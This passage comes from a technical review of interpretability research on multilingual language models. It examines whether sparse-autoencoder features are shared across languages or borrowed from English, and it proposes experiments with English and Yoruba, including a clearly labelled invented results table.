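Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to detect grammatical properties, such as past tense or plural number, from the layer 16 activations of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Each probe covered one property in one of 23 languages. They estimated how much each SAE feature influenced each probe and listed each probe's 32 most influential features. For the same property, the lists for two languages shared up to about 21 features (a Jaccard index of 50%). One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

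Some features influence many probes, which produces overlap even between unrelated properties. The sets of multilingual features for different properties overlapped by 13.9% on average. The overlap was 40.6% for masculine gender and singular number, which many languages mark on the same word. An overlap of 50% is well above the 13.9% background, but it is the maximum, not the average.

The researchers then ablated every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages. Average probe accuracy in Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%. This is good evidence that Llama represents grammatical properties with the same features in many languages.

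The probe test is much weaker evidence that the model uses the shared features. The researchers trained the probes to read the activation directly at layer 16, and the model's later layers may use different information. The test is also partly circular, because the researchers chose the features for their influence on the probes.

Their translation experiment tests how the features affect the model's output. They chose one feature each for tense, gender and number and set each feature to a multiple of the highest strength they had recorded. Llama then translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish, with 64 examples in each setting. Changing a single feature was often enough to change the translation, for instance from present to past tense, and usually left the other properties unchanged. For some properties, however, one feature was often not enough. On more natural sentences,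 the intervention sometimes failed or produced garbled text, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each property and language.

This shows that the model's output in several languages responds to the same direction. Because the strengths went beyond the features' normal range, it is less clear how much the model relies on them in ordinary translation. All four languages also have plenty of text on the web.

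*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) supports the general conclusion with better controls. Interventions learned from one language, such as those for English verb agreement, also worked in other languages. They had larger effects than interventions learned from random labels or from other grammatical phenomena.

### Features that recur but have little effect

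In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model start translating. They searched Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either language. In each model, 22 features were strongly active at the relevant prompt positions and passed a consistency test in all four settings.

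The researchers then doubled or ablated each feature at the last token of the prompt and measured translation quality with COMET. Only one feature per model improved translations when doubled and harmed them when ablated. In Gemma 2, doubling that feature improved translation in all 23 language combinations tested, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. For English to Chinese, the share of outputs that were not translations fell from 36% to 22% with doubling and rose to 53% with ablation. Doubling the feature had little effect on summarization or on finding names.

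The results for Gemma 3 are less bleak for shared features than "one out of 22" suggests. The table shows the range of COMET changes across the four settings:

| Gemma 3 feature | Doubled | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, feature 2456 (the switch) | +0.6 to +2.2 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Layer 12, feature 273 | −1.4 to −6.4 | −10.5 to −19.7 |
| Layer 17, feature 1125 | −0.7 to 0.0 | −1.1 to −4.1 |

Doubling features 273 and 1125 didn't improve translation, so they don't act as switches for it. But ablating them harmed translation in every setting, so the model depends on them, perhaps for something more general than translation. Most of the other features had small or inconsistent effects. Nguyen and colleagues tested them one at a time, so some could still matter as a group. Even so, the results are good evidence that a feature's activity in several languages is a poor guide to how much the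 model relies on it for a given task.

### Removing language-specific features

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues tested language-specific features rather than shared ones. They scored each feature by its average strength in one language minus its average in nine others, then removed the top two for each language by directional ablation in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Loss rose much more on text in the target language than on other text. *LangFIR* (2026) got the same result in Llama 3.1 8B with a different way of choosing features, and found that the harm was generally greater in later layers.

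The harm was mostly limited to one language, as expected, because the researchers chose features that were active mainly in that language. This result is compatible with separate mechanisms for each language, but also with a common concept space and a few features that select the output language. The exceptions are better evidence about sharing. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. Ablating French features raised the loss considerably on Spanish text in some layers, but hardly at all on Japanese text.

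The rise in loss may also come from the model predicting words in the wrong language, even if it processes the text's meaning correctly. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) removed the direction separating Chinese from English at layer 24 of a small Qwen model. The share of Chinese characters in the output fell from 89% to 18% as the model switched to English. When Harrasse and colleagues replaced one language's late-layer features with another's, the model became much more likely to predict the word in the new language. Researchers could separate the two kinds of failure by checking whether an ablated model still predicts the right word in another language.

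English was an exception in *LangFIR*. Ablating English features barely changed the loss on English text in most layers, possibly because the model spreads information about English over many general features. This makes the English pivot hard to test. If removing English features doesn't harm even English, finding no effect on Yoruba is only weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on English to process Yoruba. Deng and colleagues also note that they did not cover certain low-resource languages.

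### Strengthening reasoning features

Song and colleagues tested whether features from successful English or Spanish reasoning help a model reason in Thai, Korean, Vietnamese and Swahili. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For English and Korean, the method works as follows:

1. Collect the problems that the model solves in English but not in Korean.
2. Record the strongest feature on each token of both answers.
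3. Keep the features that appear in at least one English answer and in none of the Korean ones.
4. Rank these by how many English answers they appear in. Discard the top half, which the researchers consider too generic, and the bottom tenth.
5. While the model writes in Korean, add the remaining features' directions at every token, each weighted by its average strength in correct English answers minus its average in correct Korean ones.

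The table gives accuracy before and after steering with English features. MATH500 and MGSM contain mathematics problems, and the third test has ten-option psychology questions.

| Test and model | English | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Gemma | 56.9 | 48.2 → 49.2 | 49.2 → 52.4 | 48.2 → 51.8 | – |
| MATH500, Qwen | 73.6 | 60.8 → 63.7 | 65.0 → 66.6 | 63.7 → 66.6 | – |
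| MGSM, Gemma | 89.6 | 78.4 → 82.4 | 76.4 → 78.4 | – | 75.6 → 79.2 |
| MGSM, Qwen | 95.2 | 80.4 → 82.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | – | 15.2 → 19.6 |
| Psychology, Gemma | 57.3 | 32.7 → 33.3 | 17.7 → 23.3 | 40.7 → 42.4 | 8.3 → 10.3 |
| Psychology, Qwen | 59.9 | 39.4 → 41.6 | 42.5 → 44.1 | 49.5 → 53.1 | 15.3 → 17.4 |

Accuracy also rose in every case with Spanish features, so all 40 combinations improved, which would be very unlikely by chance alone. But the researchers chose the features using right and wrong answers on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates the gains. Many gains are also small. On the 311 MATH500 problems used, Gemma solved three more in Thai, ten more in Korean and 11 more in Vietnamese. If steering changed the outcome on 40 problems at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of about six problems. In Swahili, Gemma's psychology score rose only to the level expected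 from guessing.

#### The controls

Song and colleagues ran their controls on Gemma and MATH500, with English as the source:

| Intervention | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.23 | 49.20 | 48.23 |
| Selected features | 49.20 | 52.41 | 51.77 |
| Most frequent candidate features | 45.98 | 45.66 | 47.91 |
| Random features | 47.80 | 46.84 | 52.30 |
| Selected features, reversed | 46.62 | 47.27 | 46.95 |

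Random features did better than the selected ones in Vietnamese, so the gain there is not evidence that the selected features matter. The random result may not come from one lucky choice of features, since the random scores look like averages of three runs (52.30% of 311 problems is 162⅔). Across the three languages, the selected features raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points and the random ones by 0.4, but most of that difference comes from Korean. Reversing the direction lowered accuracy in all three languages, by four to six problems.

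The researchers also suppressed the selected features while Gemma solved the problems in English, where it normally scores 56.91%. Suppressing the features chosen for Korean lowered the score to 50.16%, compared with 55.09% for random features. The difference was smaller for the features chosen for Vietnamese (52.09% and 55.52%) and very small for those chosen for Thai (54.02% and 55.16%). This is fairly good evidence that Gemma uses the features chosen for Korean when it reasons in English.

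The study didn't ablate the features during Korean reasoning as a matching test, which would show whether the model already relies on them there. Strengthening a feature shows only that Korean reasoning can benefit from it. The reversed direction comes closest to ablation, but it subtracts a fixed vector whether or not the features are active.

Other checks are more encouraging. Of 28 features chosen for Korean, 25 were also active on Korean text, though usually more weakly than on English, so they don't merely represent English words. One feature's activation peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean. Steering with English features hardly changed the language of the answers, but steering with Spanish features on MATH500 reduced the share of Gemma's output in Vietnamese from 99.0% to 89.7%. Features chosen for Korean also raised Gemma's MGSM score in Bengali from 75.6% to 78.8%, while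 features chosen for Bengali raised it to 81.2%.

Overall, the study provides suggestive evidence that some English reasoning features can help in Korean. The case for Thai and Vietnamese is weak.

### A language switch that sparse features don't reproduce

Qian and Scherrer used patching to find out when a model settles on a language and when it settles on content. They took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction but badly in another, such as from Hindi to English and from Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, at one layer at a time. They compared four versions of the patch:

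- the activation from the same sentence
- the activation from a different sentence
- the average activation over all good runs
- the average difference between good and bad runs, added to the existing activation.

When the good run translated into English, all four versions began to switch the output to English between layers 15 and 16. On a 0–100 scale, similarity to the English reference translation rose from 6–8 points above the unpatched level to 29–32 points above it. The effect didn't depend on the sentence, so the patch must have supplied a general signal to write English.

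Content began to transfer one layer later. On multiple-choice reading questions, patching from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Patching from a different question gave about 25%, the level of guessing. English began to transfer at layer 18 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, and content again followed one layer later.

Qian and Scherrer describe the first signal as an English default. The patch alone doesn't establish this, because it came from runs whose prompts asked for English, but two other results support their reading. Most switches to languages other than English came much later, at layers 22 to 24. When the model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the logit lens showed English function words rising after layer 16 and fading before the end. The Nynorsk result is only moderate support, because the source text was English and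 the logit lens can exaggerate the role of English.

#### The attempt with sparse features

They then tried to reproduce the switch with SAE features. At each layer, they picked three to seven features clearly tied to the languages involved. They removed the original language's features, added the English ones, or did both. The full patches had put 76–97% of outputs into English. With the sparse features, the share of English outputs stayed at its normal 0–5%, even at four times the strength.

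The SAE's directions partly explain the difference between the good and bad runs. At layer 13, the top 50 features could account for 80% of the squared length of the average difference, but at layers 15 and 16, where the switch happens, they could account for only about 50%. Using 100 features raised the figure for layer 15 only from 48% to 54%. The switch therefore seems to depend on many features, on the SAE's error, or on both.

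This is compatible with the large effects that Deng and colleagues got from two features. They removed a direction throughout a text, whereas Qian and Scherrer changed one token's activation at one layer, just before the model began to write. Removing something a model depends on may also be easier than making it switch to another language.

#### Why low fidelity makes a null result uninformative

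Changing features can't affect information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and the part that signals English has a length of 20. With a fidelity of 0.95, the error has a length of 5, so it can hold at most a quarter of the signal, and the features must contain the rest. With a fidelity of 0.45, the error has a length of 55 and could hold the whole signal. Changing features might then have no effect even if the model depends heavily on the signal.

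| SAEs | Fidelity | Did sparse features switch the output to English? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | 0.90–0.96 | No |
| Qwen-Scope | 0.45–0.73 | No |
| Llama-Scope | 0.26–0.55 | Not tested; no feature was clearly tied to one language |

The Qwen result is therefore compatible with almost any explanation, and only the Gemma result is informative. It shows that a few hand-picked features can't produce the switch, though a much larger set might. Likewise, if a dictionary trained on English reconstructs Yoruba activations badly, ablating its features may leave the model's Yoruba unharmed only because the dictionary missed the part of the activations that the model needs for Yoruba.

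### Completing the cross-training test

None of these studies shows that a model relies on English-matched features when it processes a low-resource language. Researchers could test this with the SAEs from the cross-training experiment. They would select the features in the Yoruba dictionary that match English ones in both direction and activity on parallel text, excluding those active only on identical tokens, such as digits. Then they would ablate these features together while the model processes Yoruba text and measure the rise in loss. They would repeat this with an equal-sized set of Yoruba-only features and with many random sets from the same dictionary. Ablating each set should remove a similar amount of squared length from the activations, because otherwise a difference in loss could simply reflect how much was removed.

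The following results are invented. They assume that a third of the dictionary's features have an English match:

| Ablated set | Rise in Yoruba loss (nats) | Rise in English loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched with English | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Yoruba-only | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Random, average of 20 sets | 0.33 | 0.18 |

A random set contains both kinds of feature, so its effect should usually fall between the other two. If the random sets ranged from 0.25 to 0.41 in Yoruba, the matched features would clearly matter more than typical features of the same size. If the first two figures for Yoruba were reversed, the languages would still share features, but the model would rely mainly on Yoruba's own features when processing Yoruba. The cross-language score could be high in either case.

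The matched features should also be ablated along their English directions. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 count as a match, but ablating the English one removes only 49% of the squared length of the Yoruba one. If ablating the English directions harms Yoruba nearly as much as ablating the Yoruba directions, the model's Yoruba depends on directions that an SAE can learn from English text alone.

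Researchers could then use patching to test whether the matched features are sufficient to convey meaning across languages. They could run the model on an English sentence about a flood and copy the strengths of its matched features into a run on a Yoruba sentence about a drought. If the model continued in Yoruba but wrote about a flood, and copying equally active unmatched features didn't have this effect, the model would be using the shared features to represent meaning.

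## Whether the features came from the larger language

Suppose a feature for floods is active on the same content in English and Yoruba, and ablating it harms the model's predictions in both. The feature could still have formed in three ways. The model may have learned it from English text and later reused it for Yoruba, which is borrowing. It may have learned the feature from both languages together, or learned a separate flood feature for each language and merged the two later.

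### Why a finished model can't show the direction

Reconstruction, feature matching and ablation are all run only on the finished model. If the three histories lead to the same feature, with the same direction and uses, these tests give the same results for all three. A better SAE wouldn't help, because it would only describe the finished model more accurately.

A finished model may contain evidence of which language a feature came from, though not for most concepts. English uses "bank" for both a financial institution and the side of a river, while Yoruba has unrelated words for them. If one feature were active on both Yoruba words, it would probably have come from English.

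The imbalance in the amount of text is also a good reason to expect borrowing, though it isn't evidence about any particular feature. The Infini-News index has 12,000 English news articles for every Yoruba one, so a model trained on them in random order would process about 12 million English articles before its thousandth Yoruba one.

Training checkpoints can show whether a feature responded to English or Yoruba first. Even if English came first, Yoruba text alone might have been enough for the model to learn the feature. Testing this requires a model trained without English.

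### Following features through training

Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. The three histories would look different in them:

| History | What successive checkpoints would show |
|---|---|
| Borrowing | One feature, active on English first and on Yoruba later |
| Joint formation | One feature, active in both languages from the start |
| Separate formation, then merging | Two features, one per language, which a shared feature later replaces |

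In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to checkpoints of LLM-jp, a family of models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. The models' training text contained 950 billion English tokens and 592 billion Japanese tokens. For each checkpoint and layer, they trained a TopK SAE with 32,768 features on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, half in each language.

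They then collected the tokens on which each feature exceeded 70% of its maximum strength. A feature counted as English or Japanese if more than 90% of these activations were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. A second score measured whether the tokens had similar meanings:

$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}}{H_{\text{token}}}$$

$H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy over individual tokens, and $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the entropy after grouping tokens with similar meanings. For example, if "dog" causes 50% of a feature's activations, "cat" 40% and "hat" 10%, the token entropy is 0.94. Grouping "dog" with "cat" lowers it to 0.33, so $R$ is about 0.66.

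At layer 14 of the largest model, most features were mixed for the first 400 million training tokens, but they responded to unrelated words. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, features became more specific to one language and more coherent. One responded to "give", "gave" and "given", and another to country names in Japanese. After that, mixed features became more common again, but now they responded to words with related meanings, such as "assign" and its Japanese equivalent. This last change was strongest in the middle layers and in larger models.

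The results fit better with features forming separately in each language and then merging than with one language borrowing another's features, but they don't rule out borrowing. The researchers trained a new SAE at each checkpoint, so they could count types of feature but not track individual features, and they didn't check which language a feature responded to first. The 70% threshold could also hide borrowing in progress, because a feature that responds strongly to English and weakly to Japanese would count as English. Japanese is also not low-resource in these models, so the results may not apply to a language like Yoruba, which may have too little text to form its own features before the model has English ones to reuse.

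Inaba and colleagues also tested whether the mixed features matter. They took 5,000 features of one type from the finished model and added their contribution, at a tenth of its strength, to a checkpoint from about 40 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better:

| Features added | English perplexity | Japanese perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 |
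| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 |
| Mixed | 18.36 | 25.20 |

Mixed features helped English twice as much as English features did. However, the researchers matched the sets by number of features, not by how active the features were, so the mixed set may have passed on more information from the finished model. The overall benefit disappeared in a variant with 1,000 mixed features at twice the strength.

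#### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoid having to match features between checkpoints by training a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for all of them. If $x_c$ is the activation for the same token at checkpoint $c$,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

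On a given token, each feature has one strength shared by all checkpoints but a separate direction at each. The researchers estimated how much ablating a feature would harm grammatical predictions at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the total over all checkpoints.

One study compared checkpoints of BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, at 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens. A feature for main verbs in English had 78% of its effect at the earliest checkpoint and 7% at the last. A feature for the concept of a boss, active in English, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish, had its effect spread more evenly across the three checkpoints (36%, 36% and 28%). By the last checkpoint, the most important features for number agreement overlapped much more between languages, especially between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from features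 for punctuation and parentheses.

These results support a gradual shift from language-specific to shared features, but they don't show which language had the features first. The crosscoder calculates a feature's strength from all three checkpoints at once, so the list of languages for the "boss" feature doesn't show which of them the model used it for at 6 billion tokens. Ablating the feature separately for each language at each checkpoint would show this.

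#### Evidence that sharing starts early

*When Meanings Meet* found little sign of an initial language-specific stage in 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. The paper averaged a concept's activation over languages other than English and copied it into the model. Even early in training, this usually made the model produce the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did. If the model had started with English concepts and later extended them to other languages, an activation from English alone should at first have worked much better than the average. It worked only slightly better when the output was English, and no better when the output was Chinese or Russian.

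The timing of the checkpoints may explain the conflict with Inaba and colleagues. EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens, so 26 evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 150 billion tokens apart, while the separate stage in LLM-jp ended at about 4 billion. EuroLLM's training text also included translated sentence pairs, which may have aligned the languages sooner. Many public models have even fewer checkpoints. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) had four to eight for each size of BLOOM it studied.

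### Changing the mixture of languages

If a feature comes from English, a model trained on less English should form it later, more weakly, or not at all. Harrasse and colleagues trained nine models to see how the mix of languages in the training data matters. They trained a 12-layer and a 4-layer model on each of four mixtures, which had 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English and split the rest evenly between French, German, Arabic and Chinese. The ninth model had 12 layers and was trained without English.

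Instead of rebuilding its own input, as an SAE does, a cross-layer transcoder takes $h_\ell$, the input to the feed-forward part of layer $\ell$, and predicts what the feed-forward parts of that layer and later ones produce:

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^\ell_{\text{enc}} h_\ell + b^\ell_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'}_{\text{dec}} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}_{\text{dec}}$$

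The prediction $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ for layer $\ell'$ is the sum of contributions from features in all layers up to that one, so researchers can trace how a feature in one layer affects features in later layers.

Since the model without English also developed shared features, Harrasse and colleagues conclude that English dominance is "not strictly required" for such features to develop. English could still be the source of shared features in a model it dominates.

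They also report that the overlap between language-specific features in the other four languages and those in English rose from about 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Two languages could share such a feature only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so the figures must depend on some other definition.

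When asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English gave the wrong answer. It activated a group of features for men and women in English but not in Arabic. Strengthening these features and weakening those that copy the word "men" produced the right answer. Models trained on 50% English or less activated the group in Arabic without this intervention. The 90% model was trained on the most English, so having a feature available in English is evidently not enough for a model to use it in another language.

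However, the design changes the amounts of English and Arabic together. Raising English from 20% to 90% cuts Arabic from 20% to 2.5%, or from about 710 million tokens to 89 million. The failure could come from too little Arabic or too much English. A test of borrowing should keep the amount of Arabic fixed and vary only the English.

### Two copies of English

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, made such a comparison. Like Gaber and colleagues, they gave English a second set of tokens, so a model could in principle reuse everything it learned from one copy for the other. They also trained models on English and French, either with separate tokens or with one token for each piece of text that occurs in both languages. The table shows perplexity in the smaller language, for which every model had 120 million tokens:

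| Training text | Copy of English | French, separate tokens | French, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language only | 48.4 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| With 1.08 billion English tokens added | 32.8 | 31.9 | 29.0 |

The smaller language has the same amount of text in both rows, so the improvement comes from adding English. A model trained on the copy alone would have needed 2.08 times as many tokens to do as well as the model also trained on English. For French, the figure was 1.05 with separate tokens and 1.27 with shared ones.

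Having a dominant language made a large difference in the experiment with two copies. When each copy had half of the text, the model did worse on each copy than a model trained on that half alone. The vectors for matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, compared with 0.28 when the split was 90 to 10. The weight changes that training would make for the same sentence in each copy were also more alike with the 90 to 10 split (0.53, compared with 0.07 for the even split), so learning from one copy helped more with the other.

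French showed no such alignment, since its activations were no more similar to English ones when English dominated the training data. With longer training, French did worse alongside English than it would have alone, although larger models gained more from English. Results from copied languages are therefore best read as an upper limit on how much a language borrows from a larger one.

Schäfer and colleagues measured performance, not features. Training SAEs on the models that had the additional English and on those that did not would show which features the smaller language has only when English is present.

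### Separately trained models

Separately trained models can develop the same structure independently, as the English and Chinese models of Zhang and colleagues did. Zhou and Salhan proposed testing for this with Goldfish, a set of small single-language models covering 350 languages. They planned to match features by their correlation on parallel sentences, then repeat the matching with the sentences shuffled to measure how much agreement arises by chance. They expected features for punctuation and numerals to appear in nearly every language.

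As of December 2026, no SAE results from this plan appear to have come out. In August, Zhou, Salhan and two colleagues published a related study of the same models, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) rather than SAEs, scoring from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange their representations of the same sentences. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average score was 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences. In the middle layer, English and Swahili scored 0.82, compared with 0.24 when shuffled, and English and Amharic scored 0.81, compared with 0.41.

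The researchers then looked for a rotation that maps one model's activations onto another's. The nearest sentence in the other model was the correct translation 89% of the time after rotation and 0.2% of the time without it. They also copied rotated English activations for a country's name into the German model. This made the German word for that country's capital more likely in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random vectors. The researchers counted any increase in probability, even if another answer remained the most likely, although the paper describes this as flipping the prediction.

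This is further evidence that separate training on different languages can produce similar structure, but the need for a rotation shows that the structure lies along different directions. If English and Yoruba use the same direction in one model, independent discovery can't be the whole explanation. Their joint training must have brought the two together, through borrowing, joint formation or merging.

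The evidence is weaker for languages with very little text. The Swahili and Amharic models come from the largest Goldfish tier, with about 1,000 MB of training text each. Among the nine main languages, similarity between models fell steadily as training text shrank to 5 MB. The study didn't test rotation or patching on its four low-resource languages.

### Adding or removing a language partway through

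If a model learns features before it has read any text in a second language, and later uses them for that language, the features came from the first language. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* that a Dutch–English model showed signs of shared grammar after less than a million tokens of its second language.

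Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger experiment in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*. They trained 16 models, each with 124 million parameters, on English and either Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. They trained each model on only one language for the first half of training, then on either an equal mixture of both languages or only the new one. English came first for some models and second for others.

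Their test is structural priming. After "The cook shows a hat to the boxer", a model should give a higher probability to another sentence with the same structure than to a version of that sentence with the alternative structure (as in "shows the boxer a hat"). If a Dutch sentence has this effect on an English one, the two languages probably share a representation of the structure.

In the English–Dutch example, priming was absent before training on the second language began and stable after 4.9 million tokens of that language. This speed suggests that the model reused grammar it already had, but it has not been compared with how quickly a model learns the same structures from scratch. The public checkpoints might allow that comparison, since some models were trained on English first and others were introduced to it halfway through training.

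When training continued in the new language alone, the models became much worse at the first language. Priming weakened but survived in all the Dutch and Spanish models, while it mostly disappeared for Polish and Greek. In the Greek case, this could mean that the model stopped using the shared representation for English, or that it became too poor at Greek for a Greek sentence to activate that representation. Features would help distinguish these cases, because researchers could check whether a feature from the Greek stage is still active on English text.

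Adding a language late in training also requires text that isn't mixed with other languages. While one model was supposedly being trained only on Dutch, its English loss fell faster than expected. Arnett and colleagues attribute this to English text in the Dutch corpus.

### A combined design for English and Yoruba

These methods can be combined in small models that all use the same tokenizer, with a billion tokens of English and 40 million of Yoruba. There would be four kinds of training run, each with three seeds:

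- *English first*: English alone for half of training, then Yoruba mixed in.
- *Mixed*: both languages from the start.
- *Yoruba only*: the same Yoruba text with the same number of repetitions.
- *Chinese first*: the same schedule as English first, with Chinese in place of English.

In the English-first runs, researchers would train a crosscoder on three checkpoints, one just before the Yoruba text begins, one shortly afterward and one at the end. They would select features whose ablation harms performance on Yoruba at the final checkpoint, then measure how ablating each one affects both languages at every checkpoint. They would also look for matching features in the Yoruba-only runs by correlating feature activations on parallel text.

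| English-first runs | Yoruba-only runs | What this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| The feature works for English before any Yoruba, and later for Yoruba | No match | The model borrowed it, and this much Yoruba text could not have produced it |
| The feature works for English before any Yoruba, and later for Yoruba | Match | The model borrowed it, but Yoruba text would have been enough |
| The feature appears only once both languages are present | No match | It probably depends on both languages |
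| Yoruba gets its own feature, which later merges with an English one | Match | Independent discovery, then merging |

The English-first runs can show only that a model can reuse English features for Yoruba, because the schedule guarantees that English comes first. The mixed runs are closer to ordinary training. If their features also respond to English well before Yoruba, reuse is probably common in practice. The Chinese-first runs test whether the source has to be English. If the model reuses the same features for Yoruba just as quickly after Chinese, the source must be a large language but need not be English.

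A borrowed feature with no match in a Yoruba-only model may still be learnable from Yoruba text, because even two Yoruba-only models won't match perfectly. Suppose 500 borrowed features matter for Yoruba, and 200 of them have a match in a Yoruba-only model. If two Yoruba-only models match on 80% of their features, then Yoruba text alone could produce an estimated 250 of the 500 (200/0.8), and the other 250 would depend on English. This estimate assumes that borrowed features are as easy to match as others.

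Finally, the English-first runs could continue on Yoruba alone. If a borrowed feature keeps its effect on Yoruba while the model forgets English, Yoruba text is enough to maintain the feature. If the feature fades and Yoruba predictions don't get worse, the model has learned another way to make those predictions.

### Cost and scale

Arnett and colleagues trained their 16 models in about 512 GPU hours, or 32 hours each. At that rate, the 12 models in the combined design would take at most 384 hours, not counting the final Yoruba-only stage. Bayazit and colleagues estimate 12 hours for a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, so nine crosscoders for the runs with two languages would add at most 108 hours. The total is well within an academic budget. Cross-layer transcoders take more compute, and Harrasse and colleagues needed thousands of GPU hours for their models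 and transcoders.

Small models probably understate borrowing. Inaba and colleagues found more bilingual features in larger models, and Schäfer and colleagues found that English helped French nearly twice as much in a larger model. Arnett and colleagues suggest that, in their study, limited model capacity may have prevented less similar languages from sharing grammar. Borrowing in a small model is therefore fairly good evidence that large models can borrow the same feature, but its absence is only weak evidence that they can't. Longer training could reduce borrowing, though, since the benefit for French disappeared with more text, and large models train on trillions of tokens.

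Researchers can partly avoid this problem by adding Yoruba late to a larger existing model. OLMo 2 7B is a good candidate because its developers trained it on English data and released its checkpoints. It has some accidental ability in other languages, so researchers would first have to measure how well it handles Yoruba. They could then continue its training on Yoruba text and fit a crosscoder to the model from before and after that training. This would take far less compute than training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, and would show, at a more realistic scale, which English features the model reuses.
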